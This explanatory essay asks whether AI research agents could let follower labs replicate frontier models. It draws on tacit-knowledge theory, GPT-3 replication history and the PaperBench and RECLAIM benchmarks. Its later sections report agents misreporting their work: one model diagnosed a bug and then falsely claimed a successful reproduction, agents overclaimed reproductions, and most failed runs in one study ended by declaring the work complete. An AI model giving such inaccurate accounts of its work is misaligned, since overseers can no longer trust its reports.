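# Whether AI research agents will erode the tacit know-how that protects frontier AI developers

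## Tacit know-how in model training and why it slows followers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them, and a larger group of followers works to match each new model some months after it appears. The leaders' advantage rests partly on resources they can buy, such as chips, electricity and data, and partly on what their staff have learnt from training earlier models.

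Most frontier models are language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, tunes the parameters until the program predicts text well. Post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant through further training on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Papers describe both stages in general terms but seldom record the failed runs, the settings the team tried and dropped, or the signs an experienced engineer uses to tell a software bug from bad data. Skill that people use in their work but have not written down is tacit know-how. Others usually learn it by working beside someone who has it, or by trial and error. Codified knowledge is in a form that others can use without its authors' help, such as a paper, a program or a written procedure.

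A follower without the know-how has to hire people who have it or repeat their mistakes, and both take time. AI research agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments, may give followers another way to get it. How much they can help depends on why the know-how isn't written down.

### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started, in *The Tacit Dimension*, from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) is riding a bicycle. To keep their balance at speed v, a rider who leans by an angle α must steer towards the lean along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to ride from this formula, and most riders do not know it. Similarly, a learner who has memorised a driving manual must still sit at the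 wheel, find the parts it names and practise the operations until they become habit. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because readers need skill to apply even a perfectly explicit text.

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same difficulty in working laboratories. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and a person who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Much was soon written about the laser, yet Collins spoke to nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, even with the help of internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories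 that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

Collins's interviews point to several causes, one of which was concealment. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and other scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The laboratories with working lasers also did not know which features mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from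 a go-between who had all the details but had never built a laser.

Collins conceded that he had picked a case that suited his thesis, a new field in which much of the skill lay in visible apparatus. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser and never got it to run. Model training differs in an important way, because software can be copied perfectly. But in model training too, it seems that people with a working system often cannot say which of its details matter, and that competition gives them reasons to keep quiet about those they can name.

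Economists have been more sceptical of the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that the term had become one that "obscures more than it clarifies" (quoted in Kimble, *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*). They argue that much so-called tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, because the effort would outweigh the benefit. An engineer who has worked out why a training run went wrong can fix it and move on. Explaining the fault so that a stranger would recognise it takes much longer, and if the explanation gets out, competitors receive most of the benefit.

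If such knowledge stays unwritten because recording it is expensive, more of it should be written down as the cost falls. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide codification into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it and writing the messages, and they argue that technical change has generally made these steps cheaper. Cheap agents could lower this cost further, since an agent can keep notes on every run for little more than the cost of the run. It can also vary one detail at a time to learn which ones matter, which the laser builders had no time and little reason to do.

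The argument has two limits. Making know-how easier to write down does not spread knowledge that a company withholds on purpose. Kimble also sets out an old objection to codification: instructions need a codebook to interpret them, that codebook needs another, and among people the regress ends only with a reader who already has some of the skill, as with Polanyi's driving manual. But a language model trained on a great deal of public code and research may already be skilled enough to learn more than a newcomer could from a paper that gives few details.

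### What a follower has to do

Suppose a leader announces a model and a follower sets out to match it. The work falls into seven steps.

1. Learn the idea. The follower has to know roughly what the leader did and to believe that it was worth doing. This is the best-documented part. Even a bare announcement with test scores shows that the thing is possible, although leaders may keep the method itself back.
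2. Write the code. Papers supply equations, diagrams and sometimes a small reference program. They tend to leave out minor choices that the original programmers made without comment, and leaders often keep private the software that spreads training over thousands of chips.
3. Debug it. A training program with a mistake in it often runs to the end and produces a slightly worse model, with no error message. Somebody has to notice that a curve looks wrong and guess why. Papers report the corrected result and almost never the bugs.
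4. Find the settings. These include the learning rate, which fixes how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of data behind each update. A paper may give the final values. It is less likely to give the values that failed, or to tell a reader how to adjust them for a larger model.
5. Choose the data. Developers usually name broad sources, such as web pages, books and code. The filtering rules, the proportions of the mixture and the examples for post-training mostly stay inside the company.
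6. Run at scale. A large run occupies many chips for weeks. Chips fail, and the loss (the measure of prediction error) can suddenly jump, so staff must decide whether to wait, change a setting or restart from a saved copy. Records of these decisions rarely become public. Meta's researchers made an exception in 2022 when, as they announced in *OPT*, they released the logbook of their work on a large language model.
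7. Decide what to change. The follower's first model will probably fall short, and the team must then pick its next experiments from a very long list. Papers present the idea that worked and pass over most of those that the team abandoned. The skill here is research judgement: the ability to choose which experiments are worth running and to recognise when an approach has failed.

Less is written down about the later steps on this list, but the point at which this happens varies by developer. Companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often publish much more about the middle steps than the leading developers do.

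### The replication of GPT-3

The best-studied case of followers trying to reproduce a frontier model is GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI made public in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, uses case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models to trace how the technology spread. It counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture as the original and scores within 2% of it on the same tests, which is stricter than the usual standard of reproducing a published result in one's own run.

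By that standard, replicating GPT-3 took 23 months, until Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier knew of only one other group that had openly tried, the independent research collective EleutherAI, and it had not succeeded. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class from those two years came from a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with a university or a state body.

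| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities concludes that the slower groups mainly lacked access to computing power, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Data and algorithmic ideas were not serious obstacles, since data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas became public. He estimates that a core team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of billions of parameters, including skill in debugging at that scale. On average, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. But salaries understate the cost of expertise because they leave out the cost of finding and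 attracting the very few people who had it.

Cottier also treats skill and computing power as partly interchangeable. He thinks only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million of computing. With about $10 million, he thinks four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could afford more failed or less efficient runs. The intervals around the two budgets overlap, and part of the difference reflects cheaper access to chips. Even so, it seems right that a team with less know-how needs more computing because it wastes more runs.

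For much of the 23 months, nobody at Meta was trying in earnest to replicate GPT-3. According to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a companion piece, the OPT-175B project lasted 78 days, 33 of them spent on training, and publication followed four months after training ended. That leaves about sixteen months before the project began. DeepMind's speed is also hard to interpret as catching up from nothing, because its researchers had already started to scale up language models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. Cottier thinks they were held back mainly by doubt that larger models would be so useful, and GPT-3 removed that doubt.

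Shared software helped the groups that had fewer of these things. OpenAI neither released nor explained the tools it had used to train GPT-3, and researchers at Nvidia, the chip maker, filled the gap with Megatron-LM, an open program for training on many chips. Meta, EleutherAI and others built on it. Cottier judges that it significantly lowered the talent needed to start such a project but did little about the cost of computing. Some skill was still needed. Sid Black, the main contributor to EleutherAI's model, told him that Megatron-LM and a similar tool were frustrating and slow to extend, though he was glad to have them. Some scarce know-how was therefore codified well before research agents, because a company other than its first owner found it worth doing.

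GPT-3 is an old case, and in one respect it was easy to replicate, because OpenAI had published the central idea and the architecture. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the top three developers would publish less about language models in future, and the leaders have since become more secretive. Post-training, which barely figured in GPT-3, now accounts for much of what makes a model useful. A follower today therefore probably has more to work out than Meta had in 2022.

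### What research agents could change

A research agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. Given a goal, the model writes code, a tool runs it, and the model reads the output as text and chooses its next action. The loop continues until the model stops or the budget runs out. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. The same model scores differently in different harnesses, so a test result measures the model and harness together.

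At each of the seven steps, an agent might affect the know-how in one of three ways. It might do the step well enough that a follower doesn't need a specialist. The skill would be no more explicit than before, since it would sit in the model's parameters, but a company could rent it by the hour. The agent might instead write the skill down, by turning its trials into notes or instruction files that people and later agents can use. Or the skill might stay scarce, because the agent's work at that step is unreliable or because only an experienced person can judge it.

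The tradeoff Cottier describes between skill and computing power makes the first possibility harder to judge than it looks. If an agent needs fifty blind attempts to reach the right result, it replaces an expert only for a company that can afford all fifty, and a single attempt at step six can cost millions of dollars. The computing power and human help an agent needs therefore matter as much as whether it succeeds.

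Followers could also gain a great deal of know-how this way without catching up, since the leaders have agents too, and often better ones.

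## Writing working code from a published paper

Writing the code is one of the easier steps to test, because a published paper supplies the task and an answer to check against. The agent reads the paper, lists what it has to build, fills the gaps in the description, then writes and runs the program. The list usually covers more than the paper's main idea, including the data preparation, the older methods used for comparison, and the measurements behind each table.

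Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, give an example from a paper on retraining a model for a new task without losing its old skills. One of the methods the agent has to build adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_RL + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_RL is the ordinary loss, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θ*ᵢ is its value before retraining, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old skill depends on it. The constant λ, here 10,000, sets the strength of the penalty. The formula takes one line of code to copy, but estimating F is harder. The agent must run the original model on the kind of data that model was first trained on. If the agent uses data from the new task instead, the program still runs, but the penalty protects the wrong parameters. The agent must also choose how many samples to use, since the formula doesn't specify a number.

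Hu and colleagues report that agents repeatedly write code that runs but departs from the paper, and they attribute this to two causes. Over a long run, agents lose track of details that the paper states plainly. Papers also leave out tacit knowledge, which people in the field pick up from software defaults or the code of earlier papers.

### How PaperBench scores an attempt

The main test of this skill is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which uses 20 papers selected for special presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers excluded papers that needed training across several machines, relied on closed models, required new data from people or gave too little detail to follow. They then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

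Each of the 20 authors helped write a grading rubric for their paper and an addendum that clears up its ambiguities. PaperBench is easier than a follower's job in at least two ways. It leaves out work at the scale of a frontier model, and the addendum may give an agent the author's own answer when a passage is unclear.

The agent receives the paper, the addendum and a machine with one A10, a modest Nvidia graphics processor. It does not see the rubric. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication, and it must deliver its own code with a script that regenerates the results. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden sites and gave a score of zero to 10 of their 646 runs. They then ran each submission's script on a fresh machine, so that an agent could not earn credit for numbers it had simply typed in. Each script could run for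 up to 12 hours, but the average was 5.5 minutes, which suggests that few of them ran the experiments at anything like full length.

The rubric is a tree. At the top stands the whole paper, below it the main contributions, and below those ever smaller requirements, down to items that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such items, and each item either passes or fails. There are three kinds, which one of the 20 papers, on predicting what a language model will forget when it is updated, illustrates well:

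- A code item asks whether the submission contains a correct implementation of something, such as the program that generates and grades a model's answers on a particular dataset. There are 3,674 of these.
- An execution item asks whether the script actually ran a given experiment and recorded its output. There are 4,076.
- A result item asks whether the output agrees with the paper, for instance whether removing one component of the method lowers its accuracy as reported. There are only 566.

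Every item and branch has a weight based on its importance to the paper. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the top is the replication score. The benchmark's headline figure is the average replication score over the 20 papers, so a paper with 1,963 items counts no more than one with 69.

Suppose a simple rubric gives code a weight of 4, execution a weight of 2 and results a weight of 4. An attempt that passes every code item, half of the execution items and no result item scores

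(4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / (4 + 2 + 4) = 0.5

or 50%, without having reproduced a single finding. A replication score therefore measures progress towards a replication. A score of 50% does not mean that the agent replicated half of the papers.

Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which drops the execution and result items and doesn't run the code. The attempt in the example would score 100% on it. They found that scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (0.48) across runs of OpenAI's o1 model.

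Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a language model does it. For each item, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files, and returns a pass or a fail. Starace and colleagues tested several judges against human grades on partial replications of five papers. They chose OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost about $66 per submission and reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds; random guessing scored 0.49. The judge did best on result items (0.94) and worst on code items (0.72), probably because comparing two numbers is easier than reading a program and telling whether it is correct. Code-Dev consists entirely of code items, which the judge grades least reliably. Hu and colleagues cite a finding by Baumgärtner and Gurevych that even strong models detect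 only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their released code.

### The first results and the human baseline

The first scores, from early 2025, are now useful mainly as a baseline. With the standard harness, BasicAgent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Most models stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they could not solve.

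Starace and colleagues then built a second harness, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and told the model to take only the next step each time. With it, o1's score rose to 24.4%, and to 26.0% when they extended the time limit from 12 hours to 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%, so the change of harness reversed the order of the two best models.

PaperBench also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. Three of them attempted each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks on the same kind of machine. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best of the three attempts on each paper continued. Work on one paper ended at 24 hours, so the main comparison covers the other three. On those, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. The model led in the early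 hours but gained little after the first hour, while the human scores rose slowly and passed it after about 24 hours.

The breakdown by kind of item shows where the attempts failed.

| Average score (%) | Code items | Execution items | Result items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
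| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The agents wrote a fair amount of correct code but reproduced almost none of the results. The human row covers only three papers and uses the best of three attempts, so it somewhat overstates how well people do. Even so, skilled people wrote most of the code in two days but fell far short of matching the results. Getting from a plausible program to the reported numbers is evidently most of the work in a replication.

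### Scores since then

By August 2026, reported scores were much higher. Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 93.0 for its Qwen3.8-Max under the heading PaperBench. According to a note to the table, this is the Code-Dev variant, run with the BasicAgent harness and a 12-hour limit per run, and averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic, replaced o3-mini as the judge. The same table gives 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.8 for Qwen's previous model, Qwen3.7-Max.

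The 93.0 should therefore be compared with the 35.4% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on code items with the same harness, or with o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, rather than with the headline figure of 21.0%. The gain is still very large, and it puts the best agents above the 72.4% that people reached on code items, although the papers and the judge differ.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's runs that puts the full score at about 0.45 times the Code-Dev score plus 5 points, so a Code-Dev score of 93 would correspond to a full score of about 47. The line comes from an old model with much lower scores, so 47 is only an illustration, and a model that writes better code probably also runs it better. But neither Qwen's table nor the ReproAgent paper includes execution or result items, where the early agents failed.

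Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released early in 2026, scores 63.5 on PaperBench in NVIDIA's benchmark table for the model. The row is labeled only "PaperBench", but the score is almost certainly for Code-Dev, since it is close to Qwen3.7-Max's 64.8 and far above the early agents' scores on the full test. The row doesn't list the harness or the judge. The harness could matter a good deal, because Kimi's launch announcement describes a mode in which the model directs up to 100 copies working in parallel. The 30-point gap between Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.8-Max probably reflects a real improvement, but its exact size means little.

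The Decoder, a news site, reports that Alibaba also gave its Qwen3.8-Max model a recent paper on choosing training data for reasoning models, with no starter code, and asked it to reproduce the results and then improve on them. The model worked without human help for about five days and used about 125 hours of computing time. This is closer to a follower's task than Code-Dev is. But Alibaba chose and described the demonstration itself, and one success would be little evidence of how often such attempts fail.

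Alibaba and Moonshot AI released these models openly, which may be the most useful fact for companies trying to catch up with the leading developers. Those companies do not have to rent an agent from the leaders to turn published methods into code.

### Contracts between paper and code

Better models and better harnesses each explain part of the rise in scores. Hu and colleagues' system, ReproAgent, shows how a harness can help an agent keep track of what a paper requires.

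ReproAgent first cuts the paper into sections and extracts every passage that implies something to build. It turns each passage into a short record with an identifier, the source text, the requirement in plain words and the kind of file where the code should appear. For the penalty described earlier, the requirement is to estimate F from the original model on its original data, add the penalty term and set λ to 10,000. A typical paper yields about 34 records. ReproAgent also searches the code that accompanies related papers for conventions the paper leaves unstated, such as how to organise the files or prepare a standard dataset.

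It then groups the records into work packages, assigns each record to at least one file, and freezes the plan, which Hu and colleagues call a contract. The agent writes one file at a time, seeing only the requirements and reference code for that file, and notes which lines meet which requirement. A reviewing step marks each requirement as met, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper, while a separate check tests whether the program runs. Each failure produces a repair ticket that lists the files to change and the working parts that must stay the same. The cycle repeats up to five times.

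The best evidence for ReproAgent's method comes from comparisons that use the same model throughout. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, ReproAgent averaged 39.7% on Code-Dev, against 19.3% for BasicAgent and 30.5% for AiScientist, the strongest rival harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reached 73.7%, almost the same as the 73.5% that another system, DeepCode, had reported with that model. Hu and colleagues also report a gain of 53.9 points over BasicAgent with Claude models, but this figure should be set aside because the BasicAgent scores are for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and match its results on the full PaperBench, which includes execution and result items that Code-Dev leaves out.

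Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the reference code, the Gemini average fell by 18.1 points, and without the extracted requirements it fell by 14.1. The full version scored highest on all 20 papers, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, even though they ran each setting only once per paper.

The cause of the gain is less clear. Some of it may come simply from more work, since the full version used about 17 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per paper and ran for 5.6 hours on average, while the reduced versions used about 4 million tokens and ran for 1.5 hours or less. The role of the reference code is also in doubt, because the system prepared no related code for at least half of the papers. For one paper, on adapting a model to new data while it is in use, the package for the central method drew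 on no outside code, yet the score fell from 54.9 to 23.8 when Hu and colleagues switched off the part of the system that supplies reference code. Their example of a retrieved snippet is the start of a generic network layer with no obvious connection to the penalty it is meant to support, yet the system gave the match full confidence.

It seems safe to conclude that a persistent checklist and repeated repair help agents write more complete code. The evidence that ReproAgent recovers unwritten conventions from other people's code is weaker, though that result would matter more for the question of tacit know-how.

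Cost is unlikely to stop a follower at this stage. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt by o1 on one paper cost about $400 in model fees. Hu and colleagues report a mean cost of $8.88 per paper for DeepCode, which scored far higher than o1.

### Whether the models have seen the answers

All 20 papers date from 2024, and the original code for almost all of them is online. Starace and colleagues could stop agents from opening that code during a run, but could not stop developers from training models on it. In 2025 they thought that the models of the day were probably unaffected because the papers were so recent, but warned that later models might be affected. Models released in 2026 have probably been trained on the papers, the original code and other people's replications. OpenAI also published the rubrics, and a model that had learnt them could focus on the details the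 judge checks.

Qwen's table gives some reason for suspicion. PaperBench is the only one of its twelve coding rows in which Qwen3.8-Max beats every rival listed. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, it scores 67.7 against 80.0 for Claude Fable 5, and on MLS-Bench-Lite it scores 41.0 against 49.9. This pattern would appear if the model had seen the papers' code or trained on similar tasks, but also if Alibaba had worked hard on this kind of task for good reasons. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

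Other evidence suggests that exposure to the answers alone is not enough for a high score. Gemini 3 Flash scored 19.3% on Code-Dev with BasicAgent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, scored 35.4% on code items. A better harness doubled Gemini's score, which should not have happened if the model had simply memorised the answers. Starace and colleagues also noted that the authors' code often covers only part of a paper, contains bugs and lacks the script that PaperBench requires, so a model that recited it would still fall short of a perfect score.

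A proper test would compare a model's scores on these 20 papers with its scores on papers published after its training data ends. OpenAI held back a set of papers for internal use, which could serve a similar purpose. Without such a comparison, a Code-Dev score near 90% is best read as evidence that agents can write most of the code for a well-described method that has been public for some time, and may do somewhat worse on a new one.

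A follower that wants a working version of a 2024 method benefits equally whether the agent remembers the code or works it out. The difference matters when the follower wants something that a leader published last month or described only in outline, because nobody has posted code for the agent to remember.

### How often people succeed

Skilled people often fail at this task too, so it would be wrong to judge agents against a perfect record. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports Edward Raff's attempts to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. Kimi K2.5's PaperBench score happens to be 63.5% too, but the two figures measure different things. Raff judged each paper as a whole after running his own code. Kimi's score is the weighted share of checklist items it met, and the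 judge most likely read its code without running it.

Raff's record is therefore the more demanding standard. The agents of 2025 would have scored close to zero on a comparable measure, since they passed hardly any result items. Current agents would surely do better, but a Code-Dev score cannot show by how much. Raff is an experienced researcher, yet he failed to rebuild 93 of the papers from the text, more than a third, so at least some of them probably lack something a reader needs. PaperBench removes much of this difficulty by rejecting papers with too little detail and asking the authors to clarify the rest, whereas a follower working from a leader's paper has to cope with whatever the leader left out.

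## Debugging experiments until they match the reported result

Debugging accounts for much of the gap between PaperBench's code scores and its result scores. If a rerun of an experiment gets 74% accuracy where the paper reports 79%, there is no error message, and any of several hundred details could be the cause.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing results from 100 recent papers, and their logs show how small such faults can be. One paper, on predicting new links in a changing network, set a parameter called gamma to 0.9. Its training script accepted that value but never passed it to the part of the program that needed it, which used 0.5 instead. The agent noticed this while reading the code, fixed it and trained the model five times from different random starting points. The scores ranged from 98.88 to 98.92, compared with 98.89 in the paper.

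The code for a paper on LayerNorm Scaling, a way of rescaling the signals inside a language model, had a bug. One line converted the name of the chosen method to lower case, and a later line compared it with a name in capitals, so the two never matched. Anyone who followed the instructions would have trained an ordinary model while believing it used LayerNorm Scaling. The agent found the bug by comparing the released file with another copy in the paper's supplement. Before using any GPU time for training, it checked that the repaired program's outputs differed from the ordinary model's.

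Version conflicts can be just as hard to notice. Machine-learning code depends on many software packages, and a paper's code may work only with the versions its authors used. For a paper on forecasting, the command that installed the authors' program also replaced PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with a version that cannot use GPUs. The only sign was one line among dozens in the installation log. The agent caught the problem at the next step, when it checked whether PyTorch could detect a GPU. Another agent, working on a paper on robot control, noticed a problem only after it had trained on data corrupted by two incompatible simulation packages. At step 233, it found that the recorded actions no longer reproduced the expert's movements.

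### The debugging loop

To match a reported result, a person or agent repeatedly notices something odd, guesses a cause, builds a small test to isolate the suspected fault, fixes it, and reruns the experiment. A bad guess about a large model can waste days of computing.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found, fixed and checked a bug while working on a paper about pretraining. It had replaced the paper's code for attention, which relates each word to earlier ones, with a faster built-in version. The loss then became "not a number", the value a computer returns when its arithmetic breaks down. The agent wrote a script that fed the same input to both versions. The built-in version used the opposite convention for a table of true and false values that controls which words the model can use. After the agent inverted the table, the two outputs agreed to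 within 0.001. A 15-step training test then gave the same losses as the original code.

The script used 0.002 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100 chip), while the whole attempt used 37. The replication still failed, because a time limit the agent had set stopped the comparison model after 205 steps. The agent reported that the replication had failed.

Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, correctly diagnosed a bug and then ignored it. In the result it was trying to reproduce, planned routes between cities were 3.25% longer than the best known, with an optional feature switched off. The agent ran the program with the feature set to on and with it set to off, and got 2.8574% both times. It correctly worked out that the authors' script treated the word "False" as true, so the feature had been on in both runs. One step later it wrote that it had been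 running with the feature off, and it went on to report a successful reproduction. Its figure matched the row of the paper's table for the feature switched on.

### What RECLAIM measured

The 100 papers come from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each one, Salunkhe and colleagues chose in advance a single result for the agent to match, taken from the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's main claim. One example is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. For 62 of the papers, the agent has to come within the paper's stated margin, or within 5% if the paper states none. For most of the others, it has to beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

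The agent receives the paper, the target figure and links to whatever the authors released. It has to work out which settings produce that figure, install the software and manage its own GPU time. Salunkhe and colleagues set each paper's budget at 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, based on their estimate of what the experiment needs.

The papers fall into three groups according to what their authors released. For 34 papers the agent has code, data and weights (the trained parameters), so it only has to run or evaluate them. For 33 it has no weights and must train the model first. For the remaining 33 it has no code and must implement the method from the paper.

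A separate model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, graded every run from 0 to 10 using the run's logs and saved files. It treated the claims in the agent's own report as unproven and traced each number to the command that produced it. A number copied from the paper scored zero. A score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction, and 6 or 7 as a partial result. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's verdicts, which agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82, about the same as for PaperBench's judge.

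| Papers reproduced | Code, data and weights | Retraining needed | No code | Share of GPU budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 26% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10% |

The best rates were therefore 41% with everything released, 27% with retraining and 15% without code. Papers without code are overrepresented in the test. Among the conference papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, 33% had everything released, 44% required retraining and 13% had no code. Weighting by those shares gives DeepSeek an overall rate of about 30%.

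Partial results were much more common. When the agent had to retrain the model, DeepSeek got at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers, Muse Spark on 23, and MiniMax on 9. The agents differed less in how often they reached the reported number.

The most common error, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing all or part of the method from scratch without checking any piece against a number in the paper. In one such run, the agent's version of a simple baseline scored 54.2%, compared with 61.4% in the paper. The gap was a strong sign of a bug in code that the new method would share, but the agent continued and finished at 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%. In 46 runs the agent did a different experiment from the one specified, in one case because it was easier to program, and in 38 it measured the wrong model file, dataset or portion of the data. Only 24 runs failed because of installation or version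 problems.

Comparing the two weakest agents with the two strongest suggests which errors will disappear as agents improve. Unchecked rewriting fell from 43 runs among the weaker pair to 20 among the stronger, installation failures from 19 to 5, and runs that ended before producing any number from 25 to 6. Measuring the wrong file or dataset did not become rarer (17 and 21 runs). Runs that carried out the right experiment but missed the target rose from 23 to 53. Stronger agents seem to get through the mechanical part of debugging and then stall when the program is roughly right but the number is still off.

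The agents seldom stalled for lack of computing power. Failed runs used 29% of their budget on average, and all runs together used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents spent 6.2% of their time allowance and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. On one paper, MiniMax's agent measured 39% accuracy against a target of about 46%. It had 31 of its 32 hours left and estimated that another full run would take about two hours, but it decided to report the 39%.

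An experienced researcher would probably have used those hours. Computing power can substitute for know-how only if the agent keeps working. A harness might be enough to ensure that, since removing the option to stop was enough to keep o1 working on PaperBench. Salunkhe and colleagues deliberately used a plain harness with no such guidance. Each run cost about $12 and each confirmed reproduction $66, so money was not an obstacle either.

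The agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax claimed 43 and had 10, but DeepSeek underreported its successes, claiming 19 when it had 27. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in Anthropic's Claude Code harness in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A company that relies on such agents needs to check their results independently.

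RECLAIM's rates may understate the agents' skill. Each agent tried each paper once, and nobody attempted the same papers by hand on the same machines, so some of the 76 runs that did the right experiment but missed the reported result may have done so because of chance or an error in the paper. The rates may also overstate skill, because all four models are newer than the papers and may have trained on the papers' code.

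A run can also pass without matching the size of the reported improvement. After the repair to the LayerNorm Scaling code, the new method reached a perplexity of 24.93, better than the paper's 25.76 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). But the ordinary model also did better than in the paper, reaching 25.07 instead of 26.73. The run counted as a reproduction even though the method's advantage had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14.

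### Results for stronger agents

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the four agents they tested were not the strongest available. The results therefore don't show the limit of what agents can do. Three of the four are open-weight models, though, so the results do indicate what a follower could do without renting a leader's model.

Stronger models have done very well at the easiest version of the task. In CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, agents rerun the code released with papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. At the hardest level, they get only the code, the data and an accompanying introductory file. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have effectively saturated the test, leaving little room for higher scores. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) responds with a corrected version and a separate set of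 19 tasks that extends to physics, engineering and economics. Current agents can evidently get working code running on a new machine, which used to take a good deal of patience. But CORE-Bench included only papers whose results were known to be reproducible from the code, and many authors release code that doesn't quite work.

People have trouble with released code too. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study by Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to reproduce eight language processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with 25% of them. The sample is tiny, but it makes 41% seem less poor.

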